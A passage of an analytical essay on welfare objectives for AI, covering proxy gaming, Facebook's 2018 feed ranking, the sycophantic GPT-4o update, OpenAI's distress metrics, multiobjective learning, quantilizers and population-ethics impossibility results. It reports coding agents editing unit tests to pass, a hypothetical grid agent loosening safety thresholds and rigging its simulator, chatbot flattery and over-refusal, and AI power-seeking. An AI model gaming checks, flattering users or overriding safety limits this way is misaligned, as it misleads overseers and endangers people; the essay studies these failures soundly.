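This reply answers the charge of incoherence, because an AI can be unsure about facts without being unsure about its goal. The programmers' complaint is excellent evidence of what they wanted, but it gives an AI whose objective is to maximise pleasure no evidence that the drip would produce less pleasure. The AI would contradict itself only if its objective were to do what the programmers meant.

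Loosemore could answer that programmers should then build that, with a part of the program that checks plans against their intentions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore criticises, calls such a check an extremely good idea, but worries that an AI told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them before consulting them. The two are imagining different designs. A rule to ask first would forbid the rewiring, but a score for the programmers' approval would not, because it is one more proxy. So they disagree mostly about how people will build such a system, and much less about how intelligent it will be.

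Language models provide some evidence on both sides. Loosemore contrasted machines that reason logically from explicit goals with systems that satisfy many weak constraints at once, as human brains do, and language models are closer to the second kind. Asked how to make a town happier, a current chatbot suggests parks and clinics without needing an instruction to rule out electrodes. On this point Loosemore and Hibbard have turned out to be largely right, since systems far short of superintelligence already interpret vague instructions sensibly rather than taking every word literally.

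But developers also train and test these models with numerical scores. Marklund and colleagues cite 2026 work by Zhong and colleagues, who report that coding agents modify unit tests, the programs that check whether code works, to improve their benchmark results. Any current model can explain what a unit test is for, so this is the gap Soares described between understanding a purpose and acting on it. The evidence is limited, because an agent that edits a test may only be following the instruction "make the tests pass" literally, and its behaviour doesn't show that it would pursue a score even if people would die as a result.

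Marklund and colleagues imagine the same behaviour in an agent that runs an electricity grid's software and has to reduce the number of outages while passing regular safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent shutdowns and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This puts the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. Nobody has observed this case, but every step resembles something that coding agents or human managers already do. "Fewer outages" is a negative objective with a floor at zero, and loosening the thresholds reduces outages in the same way that making it hard to complain reduces complaints.

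How someone gives an AI system a welfare objective therefore matters as much as the objective's wording. A ministry that types "reduce suffering" into a chatbot will probably get sensible suggestions. If it instead spends months training a program to lower the number of patients who report pain, it should expect the program to find some ways of doing so that do not help the patients, even if the program could explain why these methods are cheating.

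## Welfare objectives in recommender systems and chatbots

Technology companies have already tuned products used by hundreds of millions of people towards aims that sound like welfare objectives. Some of these products are recommender systems, programs that choose what to show each user and in what order, as in a social media feed. Most feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, meaning clicks, comments, viewing time and other reactions that a company can count immediately. Facebook tried to steer its feed towards well-being in 2018, and OpenAI has since tried to make its chatbot, ChatGPT, more pleasing and less harmful.

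### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from businesses and media. He gave welfare as the reason, saying that using social media to connect with people we care about "can be good for our well-being" (GBH, 2018).

Internal documents reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that Facebook also had a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. An objective that rewarded interaction seemed likely to help with both problems.

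To measure "meaningful" interactions, Facebook gave each post points for what people did with it. CBS News reported these values from one internal document:

| What a user does | Points |
|---|---|
| Likes the post | 1 |
| Reacts with an emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshares the post | 5 |
| Comments on the post | 15 |
| Comments or reshares with a photo, video or link | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that any "significant" comment earned 30 points, and that the score also depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The points in the table don't depend on whether anyone felt better afterwards. A photo of a new baby that gets 200 likes earns 200 points, while a post that starts a quarrel with 20 furious comments earns 300. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook valued emoji reactions at five times a like because it took them as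 a sign of a stronger emotional impression, but a strong emotional impression can also be anger.

Jonah Peretti, who ran BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of its post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. At 5 points a share and 15 a comment, that is 305,000 points before any adjustment for who was commenting. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care did much worse. One Polish political party's social media team estimated that the change had led the party to shift its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative.

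The measured results were mixed. Fortune (2018) reported that early changes to the feed cut the time people spent on Facebook by roughly 5 per cent; Zuckerberg had predicted a fall. Tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. People also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. Facebook's researchers also found that false, toxic and violent material was especially common among reshared posts.

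One fix that staff proposed was to stop boosting posts that the program expected to be reshared in long chains. Facebook weakened this boost for political and health information in 2020, after tests showed that the change reduced the spread of false content. Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change, but according to an internal memo he would not launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions". Facebook was still using this proxy to decide whether to accept a fix, even though it had evidence by then that the proxy rewarded the wrong things.

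Nobody has shown whether the change left users better or worse off, because none of the published figures measures their well-being before and after. Facebook argued that political divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed, a defence reported by Hagey and Horwitz and by Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. Some of the evidence against Facebook is weak. For example, insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence, which may explain some of the increase.

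Later experiments on Facebook and Instagram reduced reshares, showed people less from like-minded sources or put posts in chronological order. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as finding no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. This counts against the idea that the feed alone makes its readers hostile. However, the experiments changed only what some users saw, while publishers and parties kept writing for everyone else's feed, so they couldn't detect the effect that worried Peretti.

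### Ranking posts by what users say they want

If people's reactions are a poor guide to what is good for them, a company could ask them instead. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it. The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

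| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users reported that engagement ranking made them happier as well as angrier, and overall they slightly preferred the tweets it selected. Its clearest failure was in politics, where they said they wanted the selected tweets less than the most recent ones.

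Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the same answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and its tweets made readers happier. It was also less partisan, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, apparently because people don't mind abuse aimed at their opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

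Nobody used this third feed. Milli and colleagues chose its tweets from about 20 that each person had just rated, so it isn't surprising that the chosen ones had made people feel better. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants instead chose which values their feeds should promote, and a language model judged how strongly each post expressed them. The resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement order. This confirms that stated and revealed preferences can lead to very different feeds, but it doesn't show which feed is better for the reader.

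Stray and colleagues did measure well-being, over a much longer period. For up to six months during and after the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings. The new rankings promoted material such as compassionate posts, reliable news or posts that both Republicans and Democrats would value. On average, they reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on well-being. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (by 0.038 standard deviations), and spent about 20 seconds less a day on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X.

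These effects are tiny, though the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people read social media on their phones. Readers may therefore like a feed slightly less when it is slightly better for society. The study shows why a company shouldn't assume that reducing a social harm will make its users happier.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

Chatbot developers can measure users' approval much faster than any survey can. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model had begun to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive actions.

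OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This signal seems like a reasonable proxy for leaving people better off, since someone who has just had useless advice will often click thumbs-down, but it can also reward flattery, because people tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

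The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The users liked the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results, and it released the model. A second measurement can reveal an error in the first only if it doesn't share that error, and users who enjoy flattery will approve of it in a trial as readily as in training.

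OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the sycophancy came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It calls its explanation an early assessment, says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, and gives no results from removing the changes one at a time. In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy for welfare, because people have time to find out whether the advice worked. It would still miss some harms, since someone who has come to depend on a chatbot instead of friends may be very satisfied with it for months.

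OpenAI later retired GPT-4o and said that its successor, GPT-5, had reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds. By October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over harm they blame on GPT-4o, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The report also links several suicides to long ChatGPT conversations, but this does not establish that the chatbot caused them, or that the April update in particular did any lasting harm.

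### Counting bad replies to people in distress

Six months after the sycophantic update, OpenAI described a training objective much closer to a negative one. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those in which someone seems to be relying on the chatbot emotionally at the expense of real relationships. For each kind, staff and outside clinicians wrote a guide to good and bad replies, and OpenAI trained the model to give fewer bad ones.

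| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in bad replies in real use, OpenAI's estimate | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in bad replies on hard cases, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies on hard cases, automated ratings | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |

The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the other changes are relative to an earlier version of GPT-5, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Still, the clinicians' results are the most persuasive, because the automated ratings came from language models applying OpenAI's own rules. The clinicians saw a large improvement, but one much smaller than a rise from 27 to 92 per cent.

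Because ChatGPT is so popular, even a small share of its users is a large number of people. With the 900 million weekly users that Digital Trends reports for 2026, 0.15 per cent would be about 1.35 million people a week. Such rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 700 users in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 630 people correctly and about 10,000 wrongly, so the apparent rate will be about 15 times the true one. Halving the false alarms would then nearly halve the apparent rate, even if nobody's mental health had changed. OpenAI also says that rare events are hard to measure, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

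OpenAI also reported that clinicians agreed with each other about whether a reply was acceptable between 71 and 77 per cent of the time, a useful figure that companies rarely have a reason to advertise. How good that agreement is depends on how many replies the clinicians accepted, which OpenAI doesn't report. Two people who each accepted 80 per cent of replies at random would agree 68 per cent of the time, and two who each accepted half would agree 50 per cent of the time. The 97 per cent figure measures how well the model follows OpenAI's written rules. It doesn't establish that the model is right 97 per cent of the time, because the experts themselves disagreed on about one reply in four.

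The post describes 92 and 97 per cent as compliance with OpenAI's "desired behaviors". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports what appear to be the same scores, 0.926 and 0.976, but defines them as the share of replies that contain nothing its policies disallow. Avoiding a forbidden reply is much easier than giving a good one. A chatbot could score well on the Addendum's definition by ending every sad conversation with a polite refusal, which might leave the user no better off.

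### Newer tests, inside and outside the company

A single reply can also look fine when the whole conversation is going badly, for instance when a user gradually becomes convinced that the chatbot is their only friend. OpenAI's newer benchmarks therefore use a program that plays a troubled user and reacts to the model's replies. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that a new default model broke the rules in about 10 per cent of its replies in the self-harm version of this test, compared with about 3 per cent for the model it replaced. OpenAI released the new model anyway because it had seen no increase in bad replies when real users tried the model, and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

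That decision resembles the one in April 2025, when OpenAI also gave good results from users more weight than a warning from elsewhere. This time, though, it was counting bad replies in real conversations rather than relying on people's approval. But the simulated conversations are deliberately hard, and serious failures are rare in ordinary use, so a small trial might easily miss them.

OpenAI also uses HealthBench, a benchmark with a more positive aim, which gives a model credit for each useful thing in its answer to a health question. Longer answers have more chances to earn credit, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. The August model's answers averaged 2,894 characters, which lowered its score from 56.6 to 54.0. The adjustment removes an easy way to raise the score, but the benchmark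 still measures how good an answer looks to a grader, not whether anyone's health improved.

According to Digital Trends, OpenAI has since worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a benchmark that covers everyday stress and relationships as well as crises. It tests whether a chatbot asks the right questions, recognises urgency and encourages people to seek human help. Independent researchers have also found progress. A study involving the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce delusions or encourage dependence.

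ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched in August 2026, did much worse in an independent test of more than 4,000 prompts by Common Sense Media, an American child safety group. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that no parental alert arrived within an hour, even when the supposed teenager explicitly disclosed a crisis, and that referrals to crisis hotlines had dropped since the launch. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk.

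OpenAI had reported in August that 98.7 per cent of the same model's replies passed its test on self-harm for users under 18. Both results can be right, because OpenAI checked whether the model's replies contained anything forbidden, while Common Sense Media also checked whether the whole product got help to a child who needed it. A kind reply with nothing harmful in it would pass OpenAI's test but fail Common Sense Media's if nobody was alerted.

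### Does the direction of the aim matter?

The negative aims were easier to define. Clinicians could read a reply and say whether it encouraged a delusion, and they agreed with each other reasonably often. Neither Facebook nor OpenAI produced as clear a test for whether an interaction is "meaningful" or a user is better off. But OpenAI made the task easier by counting bad replies instead of measuring suffering. It has published no evidence that fewer of its users are in distress. Users' distress would be far harder to measure and would depend on much besides ChatGPT.

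The two kinds of aim also had different side effects. Rewarding interaction encouraged outrage, and rewarding approval encouraged flattery. Penalising harmful replies encourages caution, which people may find patronising. In September 2025, OpenAI began switching some users to a different model in the middle of emotional conversations, and Willison (2025) quotes the head of ChatGPT acknowledging "strong reactions". OpenAI now tests directly for excessive caution. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without its new safety notes about earlier conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) claims safer replies to harmful requests, as well as fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats. If so, better training can reduce over-refusal, though these results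 come from the company's own tests.

Facebook's points and OpenAI's thumbs went wrong, while the work on distress seems to have helped. These cases differ in too many ways to show that negative objectives are safer. The positive objectives relied on quick reactions from users, while the negative one relied on detailed guides that clinicians had helped to write. If Facebook had minimised angry emojis, it would have had a negative objective that also relied on quick reactions, and publishers could have satisfied it by finding posts that provoked angry comments instead.

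Two rankings in the experiment by Stray and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. The first promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and the second also demoted insults and moral outrage. Only the second significantly reduced hostility between the parties, by 0.042 standard deviations. However, the difference between the two rankings was not significant, and the experiment didn't test a ranking that only demoted bad posts. A third ranking, which only added reliable news, reduced hostility by 0.044, so demotion isn't necessary to reduce hostility.

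A better test would use user votes as the proxy in both cases and change only the direction. OpenAI could train one copy of a model to earn thumbs-up and another to avoid thumbs-down, have the same clinicians rate both, and ask the users months later whether the advice had helped. Many people don't vote, so training would reward the first copy for charming them into a thumbs-up, but it would not reward the second for doing more than avoiding annoying them.

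## Using limits, several goals and uncertainty instead of a single total

When a single total combines several goals, a big enough gain on one makes up for a loss on another. This may have happened with GPT-4o, when users' approval outweighed the limits on flattery. A designer can instead keep the goals separate, set limits, have the optimiser stop short of the best score, or let it leave some options unranked.

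### Three goals and no weights

David Shapiro, an American writer on AI, proposed three "heuristic imperatives" for autonomous AI systems. The GATO Framework's *Heuristic Imperatives* lists them as reducing suffering, increasing prosperity and increasing understanding, each "in the universe". A system is meant to pursue all three at once and balance them, much as people balance their needs. Extinction would end suffering, but it would also end prosperity and understanding, so a system that balanced the goals sensibly would reject it.

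We need some way to balance the three goals, because the goals alone rank few options. Suppose we score each option from 1 to 5 on each goal. An option at (5, 1, 1) beats one at (4, 1, 1), since it is better on suffering and no worse on the rest. But we can't rank (5, 1, 1) against (1, 5, 1) without deciding how much prosperity is worth a given reduction in suffering. If the scores are independent and never tie, one of two options beats the other on all three goals only a quarter of the time. With ten goals, this happens about once in 500 pairs. Extinction might score (5, 1, 1), and any future in which someone suffers would score lower on suffering, so without weights we can't rank that future above extinction.

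In the thread *What is a heuristic imperative?*, one participant objected that the terms were undefined, but other posts suggest a partial defence. The opening post drops an earlier name, "core objective functions", as inaccurate and vague, and another participant describes a heuristic as a fast short-cut that usually gives good enough decisions. On this reading, the imperatives guide a system's judgement rather than being functions to maximise.

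That is a reasonable defence for a language model, which can already interpret vague instructions sensibly, but it leaves all the weighing to the model's judgement, and nobody has written that weighing down. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that goals and actions are two descriptions of the same thing, so we can often infer an agent's goals from what it does. If a system keeps choosing (5, 1, 1) over (1, 5, 1), it gives suffering more weight than prosperity, whether or not anyone intended this.

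### Rights as limits

A limit removes options before the optimiser compares the rest. A hospital program might minimise pain, but only among plans that kill nobody and treat nobody without consent. These limits rule out extinction and secret sedation, however much suffering either would prevent.

The philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic aims. In his final statement of the principles of justice, reproduced in Pomona College's *Rawls's Principles of Justice* (2019), everyone has an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for all. A separate principle, which comes after liberty in lexical order, requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged most.

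A limit on what the program may do is different from a goal of minimising violations of that limit. A program that minimises killings would kill one patient if that stopped someone else from killing five. A program that may not kill would refuse, which is what people who think of rights as limits usually want, even though more patients die.

Limits fail when no plan satisfies them all. For example, a program that may neither treat people without consent nor leave them to die has no permitted option when an unconscious patient will die without an operation. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an existing training method that, when it can't satisfy every constraint, ignores the most violated ones until it can satisfy the others. This lets training continue, but it would be a bad rule for rights because the most violated right would be the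 first one ignored.

Limits, like thresholds, need a rule for risk, since nearly every operation has some chance of killing the patient. A list of limits also has the weakness Soares pointed out, because it protects only against what its writers thought of.

### Reducing suffering first, with noisy data

A designer who doesn't know how much suffering is avoidable can't easily set a limit on it. A limit of 5 units might be impossible to meet or far too lax. Lexical order needs no such limit. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents learning algorithms that put any number of rewards in lexical order, and proves that under certain conditions the algorithms converge to the right behaviour. The guarantee covers only the final behaviour, so an agent may still do harm while learning.

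Under a lexical order that puts suffering first, happiness rarely affects the choice, because exact ties are rare and measurement noise hides even those. Suppose a care home has 100 possible plans that would all leave residents with the same amount of suffering, and each plan's happiness score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The home measures suffering with a small random error. A strictly lexical program picks the plan with the lowest measured suffering, which here depends only on the error, so the expected happiness is 50, the same as for a random pick. If the program instead kept the ten plans with the lowest measured suffering and chose the happiest of those, the expected happiness would be about 91.

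The algorithms use a tolerance of this kind. They keep every action whose value on the top goal is within some amount τ of the best, and then turn to the next goal. To guarantee a truly lexical result, τ must be smaller than the gap between any two actions' values, which designers generally can't know in advance. With a larger τ, Skalse and colleagues prove that the eventual loss on the top goal is at most

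τ ÷ (1 − discount factor)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of only 0.1 per step permits a total loss of 10.

A tolerance set as a percentage works badly for a negative objective, although it seems more natural. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone who is willing to arrive at most 20 per cent later than the fastest route allows. But 20 per cent more than zero suffering is still zero, so the tolerance disappears as the program gets close to removing all suffering, which is when it could most easily pursue other goals.

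Any tolerance can also make choices depend on irrelevant options. Suppose the tolerance is 1 unit of suffering:

| Plan | Suffering | Happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 1 |
| B | 10.8 | 2 |
| C | 11.6 | 3 |

With all three plans available, the program keeps A and B and chooses B. If A becomes unavailable, the lowest suffering rises to 10.8, so C comes within the tolerance and the program chooses C. Residents suffer more because the home lost a plan it wasn't going to use. I think most designers should accept this flaw, since under a strict order measurement error determines almost every choice, but they should fix the tolerance in advance and check how often the tolerance changes the choice.

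### Adding up different people's preferences

Limits can also protect people from one another. Developers train chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the developer pools the comparisons to train one model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling amounts to a rule for combining preferences, and that the result doesn't reflect society's preferences if the raters are an unrepresentative group of contractors.

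According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best solution under the usual training formula ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to C and C to A. B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Including C therefore changes the answer that training favours from A to B, even though every rater prefers B to C.

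Researchers have tried several explicit rules instead. *Who Should We Listen to More?*, which uses a welfare objective to decide whose feedback to collect, cites earlier work that trained models to maximise the sum, the product or the minimum of different parties' welfare. The three rules can each favour a different plan for the same two people:

| Welfare of the two people | Sum | Product | Minimum |
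|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 1 | **13** | 12 | 1 |
| 8 and 3 | 11 | **24** | 3 |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | **4** |

*GTAlign* (2025) multiplies a score for the user by a score for the language model and takes the square root, so the result is zero if either side is completely neglected. Multiplying scores requires a meaningful zero point and doesn't work when scores are negative. Two people at −2 and −3 have a product of 6, the same as two people at 2 and 3, so the rule doesn't work for lives that contain more bad than good.

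Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, maximise total welfare while keeping everyone at or above a floor. Suppose plan X gives Ann 10 and Ben −4, while plan Y gives them 2 each. X has the higher total, but it leaves Ben below a floor of zero. If the system can follow X in some cases and Y in others, it gets the highest total that meets the floor by following X a third of the time, which gives Ben an average of 0 and Ann about 4.7.

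A floor provably works like extra weight on the people it protects. In this example, X and Y become equally good if Ben's welfare counts one and a third times as much as Ann's. So a floor still implies an exchange rate between people, but the rate depends on the available plans and the designer doesn't have to choose it. Raising the floor as far as possible gives the rule that maximises the minimum welfare, and raising it further leaves no acceptable plan.

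To measure how floors affect average welfare, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between chatbot answers, then calculated how each person would fare under different rules. Zero meant doing as well as if the system picked answers at random. Maximising total welfare left some people below zero, as did standard training. Floors prevented this, but protecting a small number of people lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more.

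These results come from calculations, without anyone using a chatbot trained this way. The calculations also assume that 15 features of an answer capture what people want from it. Most importantly, "welfare" here means getting the answers one prefers, so someone who enjoys flattery counts as better off with more of it. Setting a floor can protect a minority from the majority's tastes, but it doesn't make this a better measure of welfare.

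### Choosing from the best tenth

A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough, such as a plan that halves residents' pain. This removes the pressure to find extreme plans, but it doesn't exclude them. For example, a satisficer could build a powerful maximiser, since that might be an excellent way to halve the pain.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016; summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, 2015) proposes a more precise rule. The designer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what a human manager would do and how often. The program ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the best tenth.

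Because the program draws from the best tenth of ordinary behaviour, it can make no action more than ten times as likely. Expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of ordinary behaviour, including kinds of harm nobody thought to measure. Suppose one in a million of the managers' plans would kill the residents while achieving a perfect pain score. A maximiser would choose such a plan every time, whereas the program would choose one at most once in 100,000. Choosing from the best hundredth would raise the limit to 100 times ordinary harm. Taylor shows that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected score.

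The guarantee is weak when the ordinary behaviour it starts from is risky. If managers' plans already have a 5 per cent chance of disaster, a limit of ten times that allows a 50 per cent chance. There may also be no ordinary behaviour to copy for a task that people have never done.

The limit of ten times can fail when decisions are repeated. Suppose a program sets a sedative dose each morning and each evening. One dose in the top tenth of those doctors give is harmless, but two on the same day are dangerous. If doctors chose the two doses independently, this would happen on one day in 100. If higher doses score better and the program picks each dose separately from the best tenth, it happens every day, or 100 times as often. Choosing each day's two doses as a pair would restore the limit, but the designer would have to know which decisions to group.

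El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that even choosing from the best tenth of ordinary actions may be too selective when the welfare measure has heavy-tailed errors. The limit on harm would still hold, but the program might do more good by choosing from a larger share of those actions.

### When every complete ranking is objectionable

All these rules still need some way to compare outcomes. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for choices affecting who exists, no complete ranking is acceptable. He relies on a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which shows that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of these conclusions:

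- Enough lives barely worth living are better than any population of very happy people (the repugnant conclusion).
- Adding a few tortured people can be better than adding many people with good lives.
- A population can be better than a perfectly equal one of the same size, despite being less happy and less equal.
- One outcome can be better than another even though everyone in it is worse off.
- Adding some people can be bad even though adding a larger and worse-off group would be good.
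- No number of wonderful new lives can make up for one person falling from just above zero to just below it.

Eckersley also gives a simpler theorem, and numbers make its proof easy to follow. Suppose 1,000 people at +100 are at least as good as any number of people at +3. We then change this population in three steps:

1. Raise the 1,000 people to +101 and add many people at +1. This doesn't make things worse, because it improves every existing life and adds only good ones.
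2. Put everyone at +2. If there are enough people at +1, this is at least as good, because it replaces great inequality with equality and helps nearly everyone.
3. Raise everyone to +3, which is clearly better.

The final population must be better than the original 1,000 people, but we began by supposing that it couldn't be. Each of the four comparisons seems plausible, but together they rank the populations in a circle.

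Learning values from people doesn't remove the problem. Their answers may be circular, and a network that learns one complete ranking must still reject at least one of the judgements that form the circle. A classical utilitarian would do this by accepting the repugnant conclusion. That is consistent, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such conclusion into a system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

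He suggests letting the system leave some comparisons undecided. It must then leave at least two in the circle undecided, because if it left only one, the other three would settle it. Alternatively, the system could assign a probability to each comparison. Every complete ranking violates at least one comparison in the circle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. In a circle of n comparisons, at least one must have a probability of violation of 1/n or more, which is 25 per cent in the example.

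### Acting without a complete ranking

A system that cannot rank some of its options still has to do something. Eckersley suggests methods such as waiting, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option. If the system has probabilities for which action is best, it could take the most likely one when its lead is wide enough, and otherwise ask a person. None of these methods always works. If two patients need the last bed in intensive care, waiting leaves the bed empty, which is worse than giving it to either of them.

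A planner that chooses at random between plans it can't rank can end up with a worse plan than the one it started with. Suppose it can't rank a future city of 1,000 people at +10 against one of 5,000 people at +3, or the larger city against one of 1,000 people at +9. If it may switch freely between plans it can't rank, it can go from the city at +10 to the larger city and then to the city at +9, which has the same population as the first but lower welfare. It can avoid this by keeping a record of the plans it has given up and refusing any plan that is worse than one of them.

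This suggests that a system that must act doesn't need a complete ranking of outcomes. It needs a rule for every situation, but the rule can depend on chance, earlier plans or a person's answer, so it needn't match any complete ranking. Korinek and Balwit also recommend partial rankings, because they think nobody can work out all of society's preferences in practice.

However, the system still has to make hard choices. Eckersley accepts that any rule based on his probabilities will sometimes violate one of the conditions, if only by inaction. The advantage of such a rule is that it doesn't always violate the same condition. It loses this advantage if the system weights each moral theory's score by its probability and maximises the sum, because that sum is again a single total.

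Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain goals would be less likely to take power away from people, and compares moral certainty in AI with totalitarian politics. He doesn't prove the conjecture. One counterargument is that a system that doesn't know which goal is right still has a reason to gain power, because power would help it achieve most of the candidate goals.

### Avoiding the worst outcomes first

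Someone who worries mainly about agony may care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about ranking all of them. Suppose plan A causes 1 unit of suffering for certain, while plan B has a 1 per cent chance of causing 80 units and otherwise causes none. B has less expected suffering, 0.8 units against 1. But in the worst 1 per cent of cases, A averages 1 unit and B averages 80, so A is better by that measure. Skalse and colleagues mention existing methods that maximise a reward while limiting an average of this kind. Such an average is hard to estimate from limited data, because the worst 1 per cent of 200 past cases is only two cases.

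*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) applies similar reasoning to AI that escapes human control. A very good future requires the right people to build the AI, choose good values, describe them correctly and avoid many technical mistakes. Gloor argues that avoiding the worst futures may be much easier, and recommends "fail-safe" measures, which would reduce the suffering an AI causes if control fails.

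Near misses are his most distinctive concern. An AI designed to create happy beings might get the conditions for happiness wrong and fill the universe with miserable ones. An AI with a goal unrelated to living things might kill everyone but create far less suffering. If so, a positive objective that is almost right could be worse than one that is completely wrong, and work that brings an AI closer to human values could increase the risk of suffering before reducing it.

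Gloor proposes a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the main one, that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. Gloor also proposes running early experiments with dummy goals. These should be easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress, and likely to lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI unexpectedly becomes far more capable. Gloor recognises that people would have to agree on the safety checks and make sure the backup starts when it should. The checks must also not share the main goal's mistake, a problem OpenAI's user trial had.

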